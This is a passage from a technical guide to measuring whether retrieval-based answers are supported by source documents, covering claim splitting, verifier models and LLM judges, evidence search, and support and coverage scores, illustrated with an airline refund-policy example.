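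| Duplicate | Both "You have 60 days to file" and "The filing deadline is 60 days" | 2 of 3 becomes 3 of 4 |
| Trivial claims | Two extra claims, "The airline gives refunds" and "Refund claims have a deadline" | 2 of 3 becomes 4 of 5 |

Lost qualifiers are easy to overlook because the remaining claim still reads well. Tran and colleagues found that FActScore's prompt had dropped "1,000" from a claim about a period of 1,000 years and turned what some people "said they thought" into a plain statement of their belief. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to prevent this by keeping each qualifier attached to its fact instead of turning everything into short sentences.

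The splitter can also hide an error by adding outside information. Suppose the model writes "You have 90 days" and the splitter, using the current policy, returns "You have 60 days". The verifier then approves a claim that the passenger never received. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against such corrections by telling the splitter to copy the answer's wording exactly, but this leaves pronouns unresolved. The risk of hiding an error may be greater when the same model writes and splits the answer, since it can fill a gap in the answer with the same information it used to write it. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write answers from a fixed set of 24 papers and also split those answers into claims.

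Duplicates and trivial claims often occur together. In a comparison with VeriScore, SAFE was criticized for splitting one remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the documents support only the first two, the score is 50% for a remark that a reader would call unsupported. SAFE also produced the claim "3.2 is a number". Claims like this are nearly always supported, so they raise the score without helping the evaluator judge faithfulness. A system could also raise its score by padding its answers with easy statements.

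Some errors don't show up in any single claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees splitting preserves truth, and adds that even a truthful split can change what a reader would infer from the text. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) rechecks the evidence for each part against the full claim. Evaluators can do something similar by giving the verifier the original sentence whenever all its parts pass. In the voucher example, this second check could catch the false "because".

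### Whether splitting improves the verdicts

The evidence is mixed on whether splitting helps a verifier, although short claims should be easier to check than long ones. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the small verifier of that name, tested splitting on statements paired with the documents to check them against, which is close to the airline's situation. The researchers split each statement into two to four facts and passed it only if every fact passed. With splitting, GPT-4's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on supported and on unsupported statements) rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while that of the largest MiniCheck model fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. The cost of running GPT-4 roughly doubled, from $107 to $212. Resolving context didn't help either, perhaps because the document usually made the meaning clear.

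Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found that the effect of splitting depends on the verifier. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore-style splitting raised the balanced accuracy of a weak verifier, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a later and stronger MiniCheck model from 80.0% to 71.1%. They explain this as a trade-off in which each small claim is easier to judge but adds another chance of a bad split, a bad search or a wrong verdict. A strong verifier gains little from the easier claims, and the extra errors still lower its accuracy.

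A verifier's errors can compound when a sentence passes only if all its parts pass. If the verifier correctly approves 95% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, a fully supported sentence with four parts passes with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Errors also compound in the strict answer score, but not in the support rate, which counts each part separately.

Bad splits seem to explain much of the accuracy lost when answers are split into claims. On a set of ChatGPT answers, FActScore-style splitting lowered GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%. When Hu and colleagues had a model check the splits for errors and repair them, accuracy rose to 67.0%, slightly above the result without splitting.

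The evidence paired with each claim also matters. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into parts and had people mark the exact sentences in news articles that were relevant to each part. Splitting improved the verdicts only when each part came with its own evidence. When the researchers repeated all the evidence after every part, splitting didn't improve the verdicts and often made them worse. For the airline, this suggests pairing the deadline claim with D2 and the card claim with D3, though an automatic search won't match claims to evidence as well as people do.

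Splitting has had mixed results on claims about numbers. *QuanTemp* (2024) attributed a 31.6% gain in its main accuracy measure to splitting. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made verdicts worse when the verifier reasoned at length, because some sub-questions led it to side issues. The verifier's repeated attempts at a claim also already covered different aspects of it, which was the purpose of splitting.

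Tran and colleagues report the largest recent gains, with improvements on all five of their fact-checking collections. These range from 0.2 percentage points on one where most claims were already simple to 25.8 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Splitting claims probably doesn't explain all of the SciFact gain, because by their count only 12% of its claims use a conjunction to join several assertions. The rule for combining verdicts may also have contributed. They describe it in one place as a majority vote and in another as rejecting a claim if any part is false.

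Splitting seems to help when the verifier is weak or the sentence is long and dense, and to do little for a strong verifier that already has the right passage. If the pattern Hu and colleagues found still holds, the much stronger models of late 2026 should gain even less accuracy from splitting.

### When to check whole sentences

Whole sentences are better when they are short, when the verifier is strong, and when the evaluator needs only the strict answer score. They also suit text full of conditions and reasons, such as contracts, where a splitter can easily change the meaning. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, used them for most of their tests of five verifiers, noting that *MiniCheck* had found little benefit in splitting.

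A score by sentence depends on writing style. Suppose two systems each get 90% of their facts supported, with errors scattered at random. If one writes a single fact per sentence and the other writes four, 90% of the first system's sentences pass but only about 66% (0.9⁴) of the second's. Comparing support rates fairly between systems that write differently therefore requires splitting sentences into claims. Splitting also allows a separate search for each claim when a sentence draws on several documents, and it helps reviewers find the faulty part of a sentence. An evaluator who needs only the strict answer score can save work by checking whole sentences first and splitting only the ones that fail.

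### Auditing a splitter

A small audit can show whether a splitter is good enough. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers and looked for claims the splitter had missed. One claim misstated its answer, and 13 others made no sense without more context. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) compared four splitters on 25 answers, with three raters who didn't know which splitter had produced which claims.

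The airline could proceed as follows:

1. Choose about 20 answers, including some with dates, conditions, negations and hedges.
2. Have two people compare each answer with its claims, without seeing the documents, so that they judge the split and not the support.
3. Mark every claim that misstates the answer, has lost a qualifier, is unclear by itself, repeats another claim or is trivial. Then list whatever the splitter missed.
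4. Correct the list, check both versions against the documents by hand, and compare the two support rates.

The last step matters because a few splitting errors can shift the score. Suppose the splitter returns 50 claims and the documents support 45 of them, a rate of 90%. The reviewers delete four supported claims as duplicates or trivia and add four that the splitter missed, only one of which is supported. Now 42 of the 50 claims are supported, and the rate is 84%.

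Even if the reviewers find no errors in 100 independent claims, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Claims from the same answer tend to share errors, so 100 claims from 20 answers give a better estimate of the error rate than 100 claims from five. The audit covers only one prompt and one model, so the airline should repeat it if either changes. The number of claims per answer is also easy to track, and a sudden jump suggests that the splitter has started to behave differently.

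## Deciding whether the documents support a claim

After the answer is split into claims, a verifier takes one claim and some text from the corpus and returns a verdict. The verifier can be an entailment model, a small model trained for this task, or an LLM judge. These differ in how much text they can handle, what they cost and which mistakes they make. The text given to the verifier also matters, because a fault in it can reverse a comparison between two systems.

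### Entailment models

Researchers train an entailment model on pairs of short texts that people have labelled. It takes a passage and a claim and returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the claim follows from the passage (entailment), that the passage contradicts the claim, and that neither holds (neutral). For D3 and the claim "The airline refunds cancelled flights only in vouchers", a good model might return 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. The three classes match the airline's labels "supported", "contradicted" and "unsettled".

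HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, applies such a model to a whole document. It divides the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which makes 31 pieces of different lengths, and scores the claim *c* against each piece *k*:

score(*c*) = highest P(entailment | *k*, *c*) − highest P(contradiction | *k*, *c*)

A score near 1 means the document supports the claim, and a score near −1 means the document contradicts it. If no piece of the document does either, the score is near 0. HallDetect flags the whole answer if any claim scores 0 or less. Its entailment model has 435 million parameters and needs less than 1 GB of memory on an ordinary graphics card.

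HallDetect flagged at least 96% of unfaithful news summaries, but around 40% of its flags were false alarms. When the same entailment model received the whole article and the whole summary at once, only 17% of its flags were false alarms, but it missed nearly half of the unfaithful summaries. On summaries of dialogue, almost 80% of HallDetect's flags were false alarms. These errors often occur because a pronoun is separated from the name it refers to, and the model classifies the mismatch as a contradiction.

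### Small models trained for the task

The usual entailment datasets don't reflect how complicated the claims in a language model's answer can be. A claim may contain several facts, and each fact may depend on several sentences. The researchers behind *MiniCheck* therefore generated training examples in which a fact holds only if two sentences are combined. One of their examples began with a claim from Wikipedia that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. The procedure was as follows:

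1. GPT-3.5 split the claim into single facts, including "The Tijuana Stadium has a capacity of 3,000."
2. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. Here, one sentence put the old capacity at 1,500 and the other described a renovation that doubled it.
3. GPT-4 wrote a document that contained all these sentences but didn't state the conclusions. The document and the claim formed a "supported" example.
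4. GPT-4 wrote the document again with one sentence missing, such as the one about the renovation. This formed an "unsupported" example. In a check by GPT-4, 53% of these shortened documents still supported the claim, and the researchers discarded them.
5. They also paired parts of the claim with each document. Without the renovation, the document no longer supports the capacity of 3,000 but still supports the 5,000 people.

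One document supports the statement and a nearly identical document doesn't, so the model can't learn to approve whatever sounds plausible.

Another method started from about 300 real news articles. GPT-4 summarised each third of an article in one sentence. The researchers then deleted sentences from each third, one at a time, and GPT-4 checked which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. They also compared each summary with the other two thirds of the article.

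The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset and trained a model with 770 million parameters. Leaving the generated examples out of training lowered its balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 59.9%. The examples made this large difference even though only about 80% of their labels were right in a sample that people checked. MiniCheck returns a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as supported. It puts claims the documents contradict and claims they don't settle in a single class, so the airline would need another verifier to tell them apart.

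Several companies released larger models of a similar kind in 2026. These "decision models" answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that decision models held the top five places on the public leaderboard of the *MiniCheck* benchmark in mid-November, with balanced accuracies between 78.5% and 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines two decision models with a general language model, tied with the leader at 79.5%.

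### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the instructions, passages and claim in one prompt and writes a verdict, from which a program extracts the label. Unlike MiniCheck, a judge can follow the airline's written rule, distinguish claims the passages contradict from claims they leave unsettled, and quote the words it relied on. It can also ignore the instructions, reply in the wrong format, or use its own knowledge instead of the passages, which later tests check for.

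A larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge with 9 billion parameters gave the right verdict on 186 of 300 claims, while one with 27 billion from the same family was right on 156. The larger judge answered "not enough information" more often (151 times versus 93) and recognised fewer of the 105 supported claims (44 versus 72). *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges whose cost per decision varied 49-fold and found that cost didn't predict accuracy. When these judges got factual support wrong, they mostly rejected good citations.

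Hobbs and Hinson saw the same strictness in the general language model they tested. Their two decision models were more lenient, accepting about 89% of supported claims but also about a third of unsupported ones. Two verifiers with similar accuracy can therefore give different support rates for the same answers, so an evaluator who changes verifiers partway through a project can't compare the scores from before and after the change.

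### Cost and length

Running MiniCheck on the roughly 13,000 claims of the original benchmark cost $0.24 in 2024, and running GPT-4 cost more than 400 times as much. Prices have since changed, but judging one question about long documents still cost 1.6 cents with GPT-5.4 and 3.2 cents with GPT-5.5 in *DocScope* (2026). Qwen3.6-Plus's judgments matched people's better than either model's did. With the two GPT models, a run of 500 test questions would cost $8 to $16, which most companies can afford. The price matters more if the airline wants to check every live answer.

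| Verifier | Text per check | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, as in HallDetect | One piece of a document | Up to 31 quick passes per claim | False alarms, especially on dialogue |
| MiniCheck | About 500 words | Fractions of a cent per claim | Misses support that lies in separate chunks |
| LLM judge | Often all retrieved passages | About one cent or more per answer or question in recent tests | Rejects good claims; may use its own knowledge |

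The length of the claim can matter more than the length of the document. The six models with the highest averages on the leaderboard score only 64% to 68% on a set of CNN news summaries, their second-worst result. Hobbs and Hinson, whose own system reaches 76%, attribute the difficulty partly to long articles. But according to *MiniCheck*, these articles average 563 words, a third of the length of the sources in a set of Wikipedia claims on which the same six models score 83% to 87%. The claims in the CNN set are unusually long because each is a whole summary. They average 58 words, twice as many as in any other dataset in the original benchmark. An evaluator with such long claims should probably split them before buying a verifier that takes longer documents.

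### Why the highest chunk score fails

If a document is too long for the verifier, the usual rule is to cut it into chunks, score the claim against each chunk, and keep the highest score:

support(*c*) = max over chunks *k* of *M*(*k*, *c*)

Here *M*(*k*, *c*) is the verifier's score for claim *c* against chunk *k*, and the claim passes if its maximum score over all chunks exceeds 0.5. The maximum is used because one good source is enough. *MiniCheck* explicitly assumes that each supported claim can be supported by a single document.

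Suppose the airline's model writes, "In March 2025 the airline shortened its refund deadline by 30 days." The old deadline is in D1 and the new one in D2. A verifier that receives one document at a time might return these scores:

| Text given to the verifier | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| D1 alone | 0.10 | Unsupported |
| D2 alone | 0.35 | Unsupported |
| D3 alone | 0.01 | Unsupported |
| Highest of the three | 0.35 | Unsupported |
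| D1 and D2 together | 0.95 | Supported |

The highest score is 0.35, so the claim fails even though the documents establish it. Splitting doesn't help, because the answer contains only the difference between 90 and 60, not the numbers themselves.

The rule also accepts outdated claims. If the model tells the June passenger "You have 90 days", the claim scores high against D1, and the formula can't take D2 into account. HallDetect's subtraction doesn't solve this. D1 strongly entails "90 days" and D2 strongly contradicts it, so the score is near 0. The score for "60 days" is also near 0, because D2 entails it and D1 contradicts it. The verifier needs D1 and D2 together, with their dates, to determine which deadline applies.

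Finally, every additional chunk increases the chance of a false match. Suppose an irrelevant chunk has a 1% chance of scoring above 0.5, and that these errors are independent. The probability that an unsupported claim passes against 100 chunks is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real errors aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but taking the maximum score over a whole corpus is unsafe.

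*SEEK* (2026) notes that larger chunks are less likely to split evidence but bring in irrelevant text. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tried chunks of 1 to 20 sentences on a set of claims about Wikipedia. Accuracy was lower with chunks of fewer than five sentences, peaked at 15 sentences and dropped slightly after that.

### Searching the corpus for evidence

When a verifier has to search a large corpus, the search system usually turns the claim into a query, ranks the chunks, reranks the best ones with a slower, more accurate model, and gives the verifier the top few together. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* uses the top five.

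*VeriFin* (2026), which checks claims about company accounts, adds details to make the search more precise. It limits the search to the right company filing, works out which figures the question needs, and writes a separate query for each figure with the period and the type of financial statement. It then ranks each chunk by

similarity in meaning + λ × overlap in exact words,

where λ sets the weight of exact matches. Exact words matter in tables, where a row label such as "net revenue" may be the only clue to what a number means.

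A search that uses the claim's wording tends to find text that agrees with it. If the claim is "You have 90 days", a query containing "90 days" will favour D1. The airline should also search for "refund deadline, flight cancelled June 2025", without the number, so that D2 has a fair chance of appearing. Each chunk should keep its document's title and date, because a sentence about 60 days is little use if the start date is in another chunk.

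In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder the task becomes when a model has to find the evidence itself. They had six models label 1,738 claims, taken from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, as supported, refuted or not settled by the evidence. When the models received only the deciding passage, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on a 0-to-1 scale that averages performance over the three labels. When they received extracts from up to ten web pages, one of which contained that passage, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost some accuracy when given a full page instead of the passage, but lost almost no more when given several pages. Smaller open models mostly lost accuracy at both steps. A verifier that does well on hand-picked passages may therefore do much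 worse on the results of a real search.

### From local checks to the full context

If all the retrieved passages fit into one prompt, a judge can check chunks first and then the whole. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, built a verifier that does this. Their example is a help-desk answer about a free trial. One of its claims is that verified new users can get a one-time extension of seven days, and the evidence lies in three sentences:

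- Only the free-trial plan qualifies for the extension.
- Only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity.
- Users who qualify may request one extension of seven days.

RT4CHART first compares each claim with overlapping windows of text. In the example, each window holds two sentences, so none contains all three pieces of evidence and every local verdict is "not in context". RT4CHART combines the local verdicts by a fixed rule. A claim counts as contradicted if any window contradicts it, supported if at least one window supports it and none contradicts it, and not in context otherwise.

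The judge then checks the claim again with the full context. If a window supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points to that window as a hint, but the judge must still search for evidence from scratch. If no window settled the claim, the judge searches without a hint. For the claim about the extension, the judge now combines the three sentences and returns "supported". Another claim in the answer, that the trial includes priority email support, remains unsupported because the context never mentions it.

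The same procedure could handle the airline's two deadlines. Checking "You have 60 days" against a window with D1 would produce a local verdict of contradiction, but the judge could overturn it because the full context also contains D2 and its start date.

Yu and colleagues normally used GPT-4o mini as the judge and windows of 25 sentences that overlapped by 10. They measured performance with F1, which is high only if a detector catches most unfaithful answers and raises few false alarms. On 408 answers with carefully revised labels, RT4CHART scored 0.776 and the best of four rival detectors scored 0.424. But GPT-4o mini scored 0.727 with a single direct prompt, so most of RT4CHART's lead seems to come from using an LLM judge at all. Without the check against the full context, RT4CHART's score fell to 0.740.

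On a larger set of 2,675 answers, RT4CHART scored 0.845 with or without that check. The check caught more unfaithful answers but also raised more false alarms. The labels in this set may favour LLM judges somewhat, because Yu and colleagues re-examined only the answers on which an LLM disagreed with the original labels. On the same set, windows of 15 sentences did worse than windows of 25, with an F1 of at most 0.777 compared with 0.840.

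Checking an answer with RT4CHART costs about one cent. It sometimes misses a change in certainty, such as "may" in the source becoming "will" in the answer. It also tends to reject faithful answers when the context repeats or contradicts itself, which is likely to happen when a company keeps old versions of its manuals. RT4CHART doesn't search beyond the passages it receives, so checking an answer against a large corpus still requires a search first.

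### When the input changes the verdicts

In May 2026, Cochran compared a RAG system with a wiki that Claude Opus 4.7 had compiled from the same 24 papers. Cochran registered the main predictions and scoring rules in advance, but later added a check in which GPT-5.4 compared each cited claim with the passages the answer cited for it. The wiki's claims seemed far better supported, but Cochran then found that the script had given GPT-5.4 only the first 1,500 characters of each passage. This truncated the evidence for 128 of the 132 RAG claims and none of the 241 wiki claims, because the RAG system cited chunks of about 2,500 characters and the wiki cited excerpts of about 430.

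| Cited claims | First figures | Corrected, on full passages |
|---|---|---|
| RAG: supported | 18.9% | 53.8% |
| RAG: unsupported | 34.1% | 12.1% |
| Wiki: supported | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Wiki: unsupported | 6.2% | 7.1% |

The remaining claims were partly supported or contradicted. On supported claims, the correction turned a 21-point lead for the wiki into a 12-point lead for RAG. Cochran also reran the RAG claims with the cut still in place. Only 19 verdicts changed, compared with 57 on full passages, so random variation between runs can't explain the reversal. The corrected verdicts still differed from those of two human annotators on about a third of a sample.

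The wiki's figures are also limited because its "documents" were pages that a language model had written, so a claim could match the page it cited and still misreport the original paper. A verifier for a document-bound system should check claims against the original text.

Extra text in the prompt can also distort the verdicts. Niwa and colleagues first gave their models a claim, its date and the passage that decided it, then added the user's question and the full answer the claim came from. With these additions, the open model LLM-jp-4 labelled 93% of claims "supported", up from 54%, even though the prompt told it to judge only the target claim and not to treat the answer as evidence. Human annotators had found support for 53%. All four open models, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters, lost about half of their score, whereas GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost little.

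This is a reason to make each claim self-contained during the split and then leave the answer out of the judge's prompt. It also limits the common practice of saving money by checking a whole answer in one call. *MiniCheck* reports that GPT-4 could check all the sentences of a summary this way with nearly the same accuracy and at 40% of the cost, but a weaker judge that receives the whole answer may approve almost everything.

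The airline could not have seen either problem from the verdicts alone. It should store the exact text of every prompt, compare the length of each passage before and after it enters the prompt, and read a few prompts in full whenever the script changes. It should also add some claims with known verdicts, including one whose evidence is in the last line of a long passage.

### Showing the judge labelled answers

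A judge can also learn the evaluator's standard from examples. In FaithJudge, by Tamber and colleagues, the prompt contains the source, several other models' answers based on it, and the annotators' notes on each answer. These notes mark the faulty words, the relevant part of the source and the type of error. When the judge assesses a new answer, it can use the examples to see where models tend to go wrong with this source and how strict the annotators were.

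Tamber and colleagues got their large gain on FaithBench with this method, on a test that left out the grey-area summaries. When they included those summaries and counted them as errors, o3-mini's balanced accuracy as the judge was 65.2% without examples and 77.6% with them. On another dataset, examples raised balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 85.1% for business descriptions written from structured data, from 80.3% to 84.9% for summaries, and from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers to questions. The gain was smallest for question answering, which is closest to what the airline needs.

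FaithJudge also ranked models more accurately than HHEM, the small trained detector behind an earlier leaderboard from the same company. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the human labels, and HHEM ordered 16 differently.

The method needs people to label answers about the same source, so it can't check the answer to a passenger's new question, but it suits a fixed test set. The airline could have staff label five answers from different models for each test question once, then reuse those labels each time it tests a new version of its system.

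### A judge prompt for the airline

A prompt for the airline's judge could contain these parts, in this order:

1. The task: decide whether the airline's documents support the claim, not whether the claim is true.
2. The airline's written rule for support, including which deadline applies to which flights.
3. The documents in full, each with its title and date.
4. One self-contained claim, including the date of the cancellation, without the passenger's question or the rest of the answer.
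5. The reply format: first an exact quotation and the name of its document, or "none", and then one label, which is supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsettled.

A short program can check that each quotation appears in the document. It should send any "supported" or "contradicted" verdict without a valid quotation to a person for review. Some of these verdicts will be correct. For example, a claim that the documents give no payment time may be supported, but there would be no passage to quote as evidence.

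For a flight cancelled in June 2025, a judge that follows the prompt should return these verdicts on the four claims that illustrated truth and support:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds go to the original card. | D3, on the original card | Supported |
| EU law requires a refund within seven days. | None | Unsettled |
| After 60 days you have no right to a refund. | D2, on the 60-day deadline | Supported |
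| The airline refunds cancelled flights only in vouchers. | D3, on the original card | Contradicted |

The judge is most likely to misjudge the two middle claims, because its training data may have included EU law. It could approve the seven-day claim because it is true, and reject the claim about losing the refund after 60 days because it is false. The quotation check would catch the wrong approval, since no document mentions seven days, but it would miss a wrong "unsettled" on the 60-day claim, because that label needs no quotation. Staff should therefore read a sample of the unsettled verdicts too.

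## Turning claim verdicts into a score

After the judge labels the claims in a few hundred answers, the airline wants to combine the labels into one or two numbers it can act on. It can do this in several reasonable ways, and the resulting scores can differ by 40 points or more even if every label is right.

### Support rate and strict answer score

Suppose the system gives *N* answers. Answer *i* contains *nᵢ* claims, and the documents support *sᵢ* of them. Under the airline's rule, claims with the labels "partly supported", "contradicted" and "unsettled" count in *nᵢ* but not in *sᵢ*. With Σ for a sum over all the answers, the formulas are:

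pooled support rate = Σ*sᵢ* / Σ*nᵢ*

averaged support rate = (1/*N*) × Σ(*sᵢ* / *nᵢ*)

strict answer score = (number of answers in which *sᵢ* = *nᵢ*) / *N*

The pooled rate is the chance that a claim picked at random from all the system's answers is supported. The averaged rate is the mean of the individual answers' scores, so it describes a typical answer. The strict score is the chance that a passenger receives an answer with no unsupported claims.

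If a short answer has support for 1 of its 2 claims and a long one has support for all 18, the pooled rate is 19 of 20, or 95%. The averaged rate is (50% + 100%) / 2, or 75%, and the strict score is 50%. The pooled rate gives the long answer nine times the weight of the short one. That makes sense for a publisher who has to correct every unsupported sentence across many reports. It makes less sense for the airline, because supported claims in one passenger's answer don't help a passenger who got a different answer. Min and colleagues averaged FActScore by answer. Anyone who publishes a "support rate" should specify which version it is.

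The strict score falls quickly as answers get longer. If each claim has a 95% chance of support and the errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims passes with probability 0.95ⁿ:

| Claims per answer | Answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

A company could truthfully advertise a support rate of 95% while four in ten of its ten-claim answers contain something unsupported.

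Real errors aren't independent, since one missing passage can leave several claims in the same answer unsupported. Suppose 100 answers contain ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported. If those 50 claims are all in different answers, only 50 answers pass the strict test of having every claim supported. If they fill five answers, the other 95 pass. The support rate is 95% in both cases, whether it is pooled over all claims or averaged across answers, so the strict score can't be calculated from it.

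The strict score also doesn't reflect how bad an answer is. An answer with one minor claim that the documents don't settle fails, just as an answer with ten invented claims does. That suits a hospital, where a single wrong dose can harm a patient. The support rate is better for tracking gradual progress, because it rises when a developer fixes one of three errors in an answer, while the strict score stays the same.

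### Padded answers and short answers

Adding a supported claim raises the support rate, even if the claim is useless. With the full split, the documents support 2 of the 4 claims in the airline's answer. Suppose the model adds that the airline gives refunds, that it has rules about them, that refund claims have a deadline, and that the deadline is a number of days. D2 supports all four additions, so the rate rises from 2 of 4 (50%) to 6 of 8 (75%). The passenger has learned nothing new, and both seven-day claims remain in the answer. In general, *k* such additions change a support rate of *s*/*n* to (*s* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*), which approaches 100% as *k* grows.

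Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest support rate may simply end up with the wordiest one. (Added phrases can also mislead the verifier itself, which is a separate problem.)

Padding an answer doesn't help it under the strict score, because the unsupported claims still fail it, but shortening it can. If 95% of a system's claims are supported, cutting its answers from ten claims to three would raise its strict score from 60% to 86%, even though each claim would be no more likely to be supported. Short answers can also do well on the support rate. "You have 60 days to file" scores 1 of 1, although it leaves out where the money goes, which D3 also covers and the passenger may well have wanted to know.

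An answer can even pass because it says so little. Jacovi and colleagues describe a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, according to its annual report. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report fully supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell.

### Coverage

To detect missing content, the evaluator needs a list of what a good answer should contain. For each test question, let *F* be the list of needed facts. Then

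coverage = (facts in *F* that the answer states or clearly implies) / (all facts in *F*),

averaged over the questions. This measures how much of what the passenger needed was in the answer.

Every fact on the list has to come from the corpus. If the airline's staff put the EU's seven-day rule on the list, the system would gain coverage by answering from memory. For the question "How fast will you pay?", the only item on the list should be that the documents give no payment time.

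The facts on a list also differ in importance. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer describe a way to weight them in a work of April 2026, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*. An LLM judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and from 1 to 5 for salience (how central it is to the topic). The method rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, and adds the two together:

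importance = α × relevance + β × salience

The constants α and β set the balance, and both are 1 in the main version. Weighted coverage is then

(total importance of the facts the answer covers) / (total importance of all the facts on the list).

For the passenger with the cancelled June flight, the airline might list three facts. The 60-day deadline gets 5 and 5, so its importance is 1 + 1 = 2. The refund to the original card gets 4 and 4, which gives 1.5. The voucher option gets 3 and 2, which gives 0.75. The total importance is 4.25.

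| Answer | Support rate | Every claim supported? | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer, fully split | 2 of 4 (50%) | No | 2 of 3 (67%) | 82% |
| The same with four trivial claims | 6 of 8 (75%) | No | 2 of 3 (67%) | 82% |
| 60 days only | 1 of 1 (100%) | Yes | 1 of 3 (33%) | 47% |
| Card and voucher only | 2 of 2 (100%) | Yes | 2 of 3 (67%) | 53% |
| Deadline, card and voucher | 3 of 3 (100%) | Yes | 3 of 3 (100%) | 100% |

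Padding changes neither coverage figure. The fourth answer has the same plain coverage as the first, but its weighted coverage is lower because it leaves out the deadline, the fact most likely to cost the passenger money.

Coverage can be low because the search step missed the passage containing a fact, or because the model had the passage and left the fact out. The airline can tell these causes apart by calculating coverage again, counting only the facts that appear in the retrieved passages.

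### What happened when researchers measured coverage

Jafari and colleagues built their fact lists automatically. For each question they retrieved documents, had a language model extract short facts from them, merged near-duplicates, and ranked the remaining facts by importance. They then split each model's answer into claims, checked the claims against the same documents, and checked the listed facts against the claims.

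They tested six fairly small or old models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 183 biographies and on 200 questions from each of two other collections, LongFact and LongForm. The models received only the question, so this was a test of memory and not of a document system. The ranges over the six models were:

| Questions | Claims supported | Listed facts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6% to 14% | 3% to 11% |
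| LongFact | 29% to 39% | 30% to 44% |
| LongForm | 20% to 33% | 4% to 9% |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at precision (their term for the support rate) than at covering the facts. This is clearly true on LongForm, but the gap is a few points on the biographies. On LongFact, three of the six models had a support rate lower than the share of listed facts they covered.

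The absolute numbers look too low to trust. FActScore, on the same 183 people, found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims in 2023. The new lists held only about 11 facts per biography, so the retrieved evidence probably failed to support many true claims. The coverage figures are also questionable, because the lists probably include facts that a good answer could omit. The model that extracted the facts was instructed to look for "something unusual about the topic" and avoid general statements.

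On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38. Gemini covered only slightly more of the facts that mattered (44.4% against 42.6%), and its support rate was ten points lower (28.6% against 38.6%).

When the researchers shortened each list to its one or five most important facts, models covered those facts fairly well. They were less reliable on the complete list. This is more reassuring for a help desk than for a law firm, where a lower-ranked fact in a case file may decide the case.

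Other ways of setting the target are worse. Jafari and colleagues criticise an earlier method that divides the number of supported claims by the median number of claims that a group of models produced. Any supported claim counts towards that target, so padding would raise the score again. For a fixed corpus and fixed test questions, it is simplest for someone who knows the documents to write the list by hand, perhaps starting from an automatic draft.

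Coverage isn't enough on its own either, because it rises with answer length. A system that answered every question by pasting the entire corpus would get full marks for support, strictness and coverage. Evaluators should therefore report average answer length next to the scores.

F1 combines a support rate *P* and a coverage *R* into their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It is low if either is low, but it does not show which one. Requiring an answer to pass two separate tests is easier to interpret. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions about images. Annotators list facts for each question and mark the essential ones. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage test on 67.7% of questions and the contradiction test on 58.8%,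 while GPT-5 passed them on 59.9% and 64.7%. The two models passed both tests on similar shares of questions, 46.9% and 44.1%, although Gemini tended to include more and GPT-5 to make fewer mistakes.

### Refusals and answers without claims

If the model replies "I can't help with that", the answer contains no claims and its support rate is 0/0. The software still has to assign a score, and that choice can matter more than anything else in the formula. The strict score has the same problem, but less obviously. "Every claim is supported" is logically true of an answer with no claims, so a program that follows the definition literally will pass that answer.

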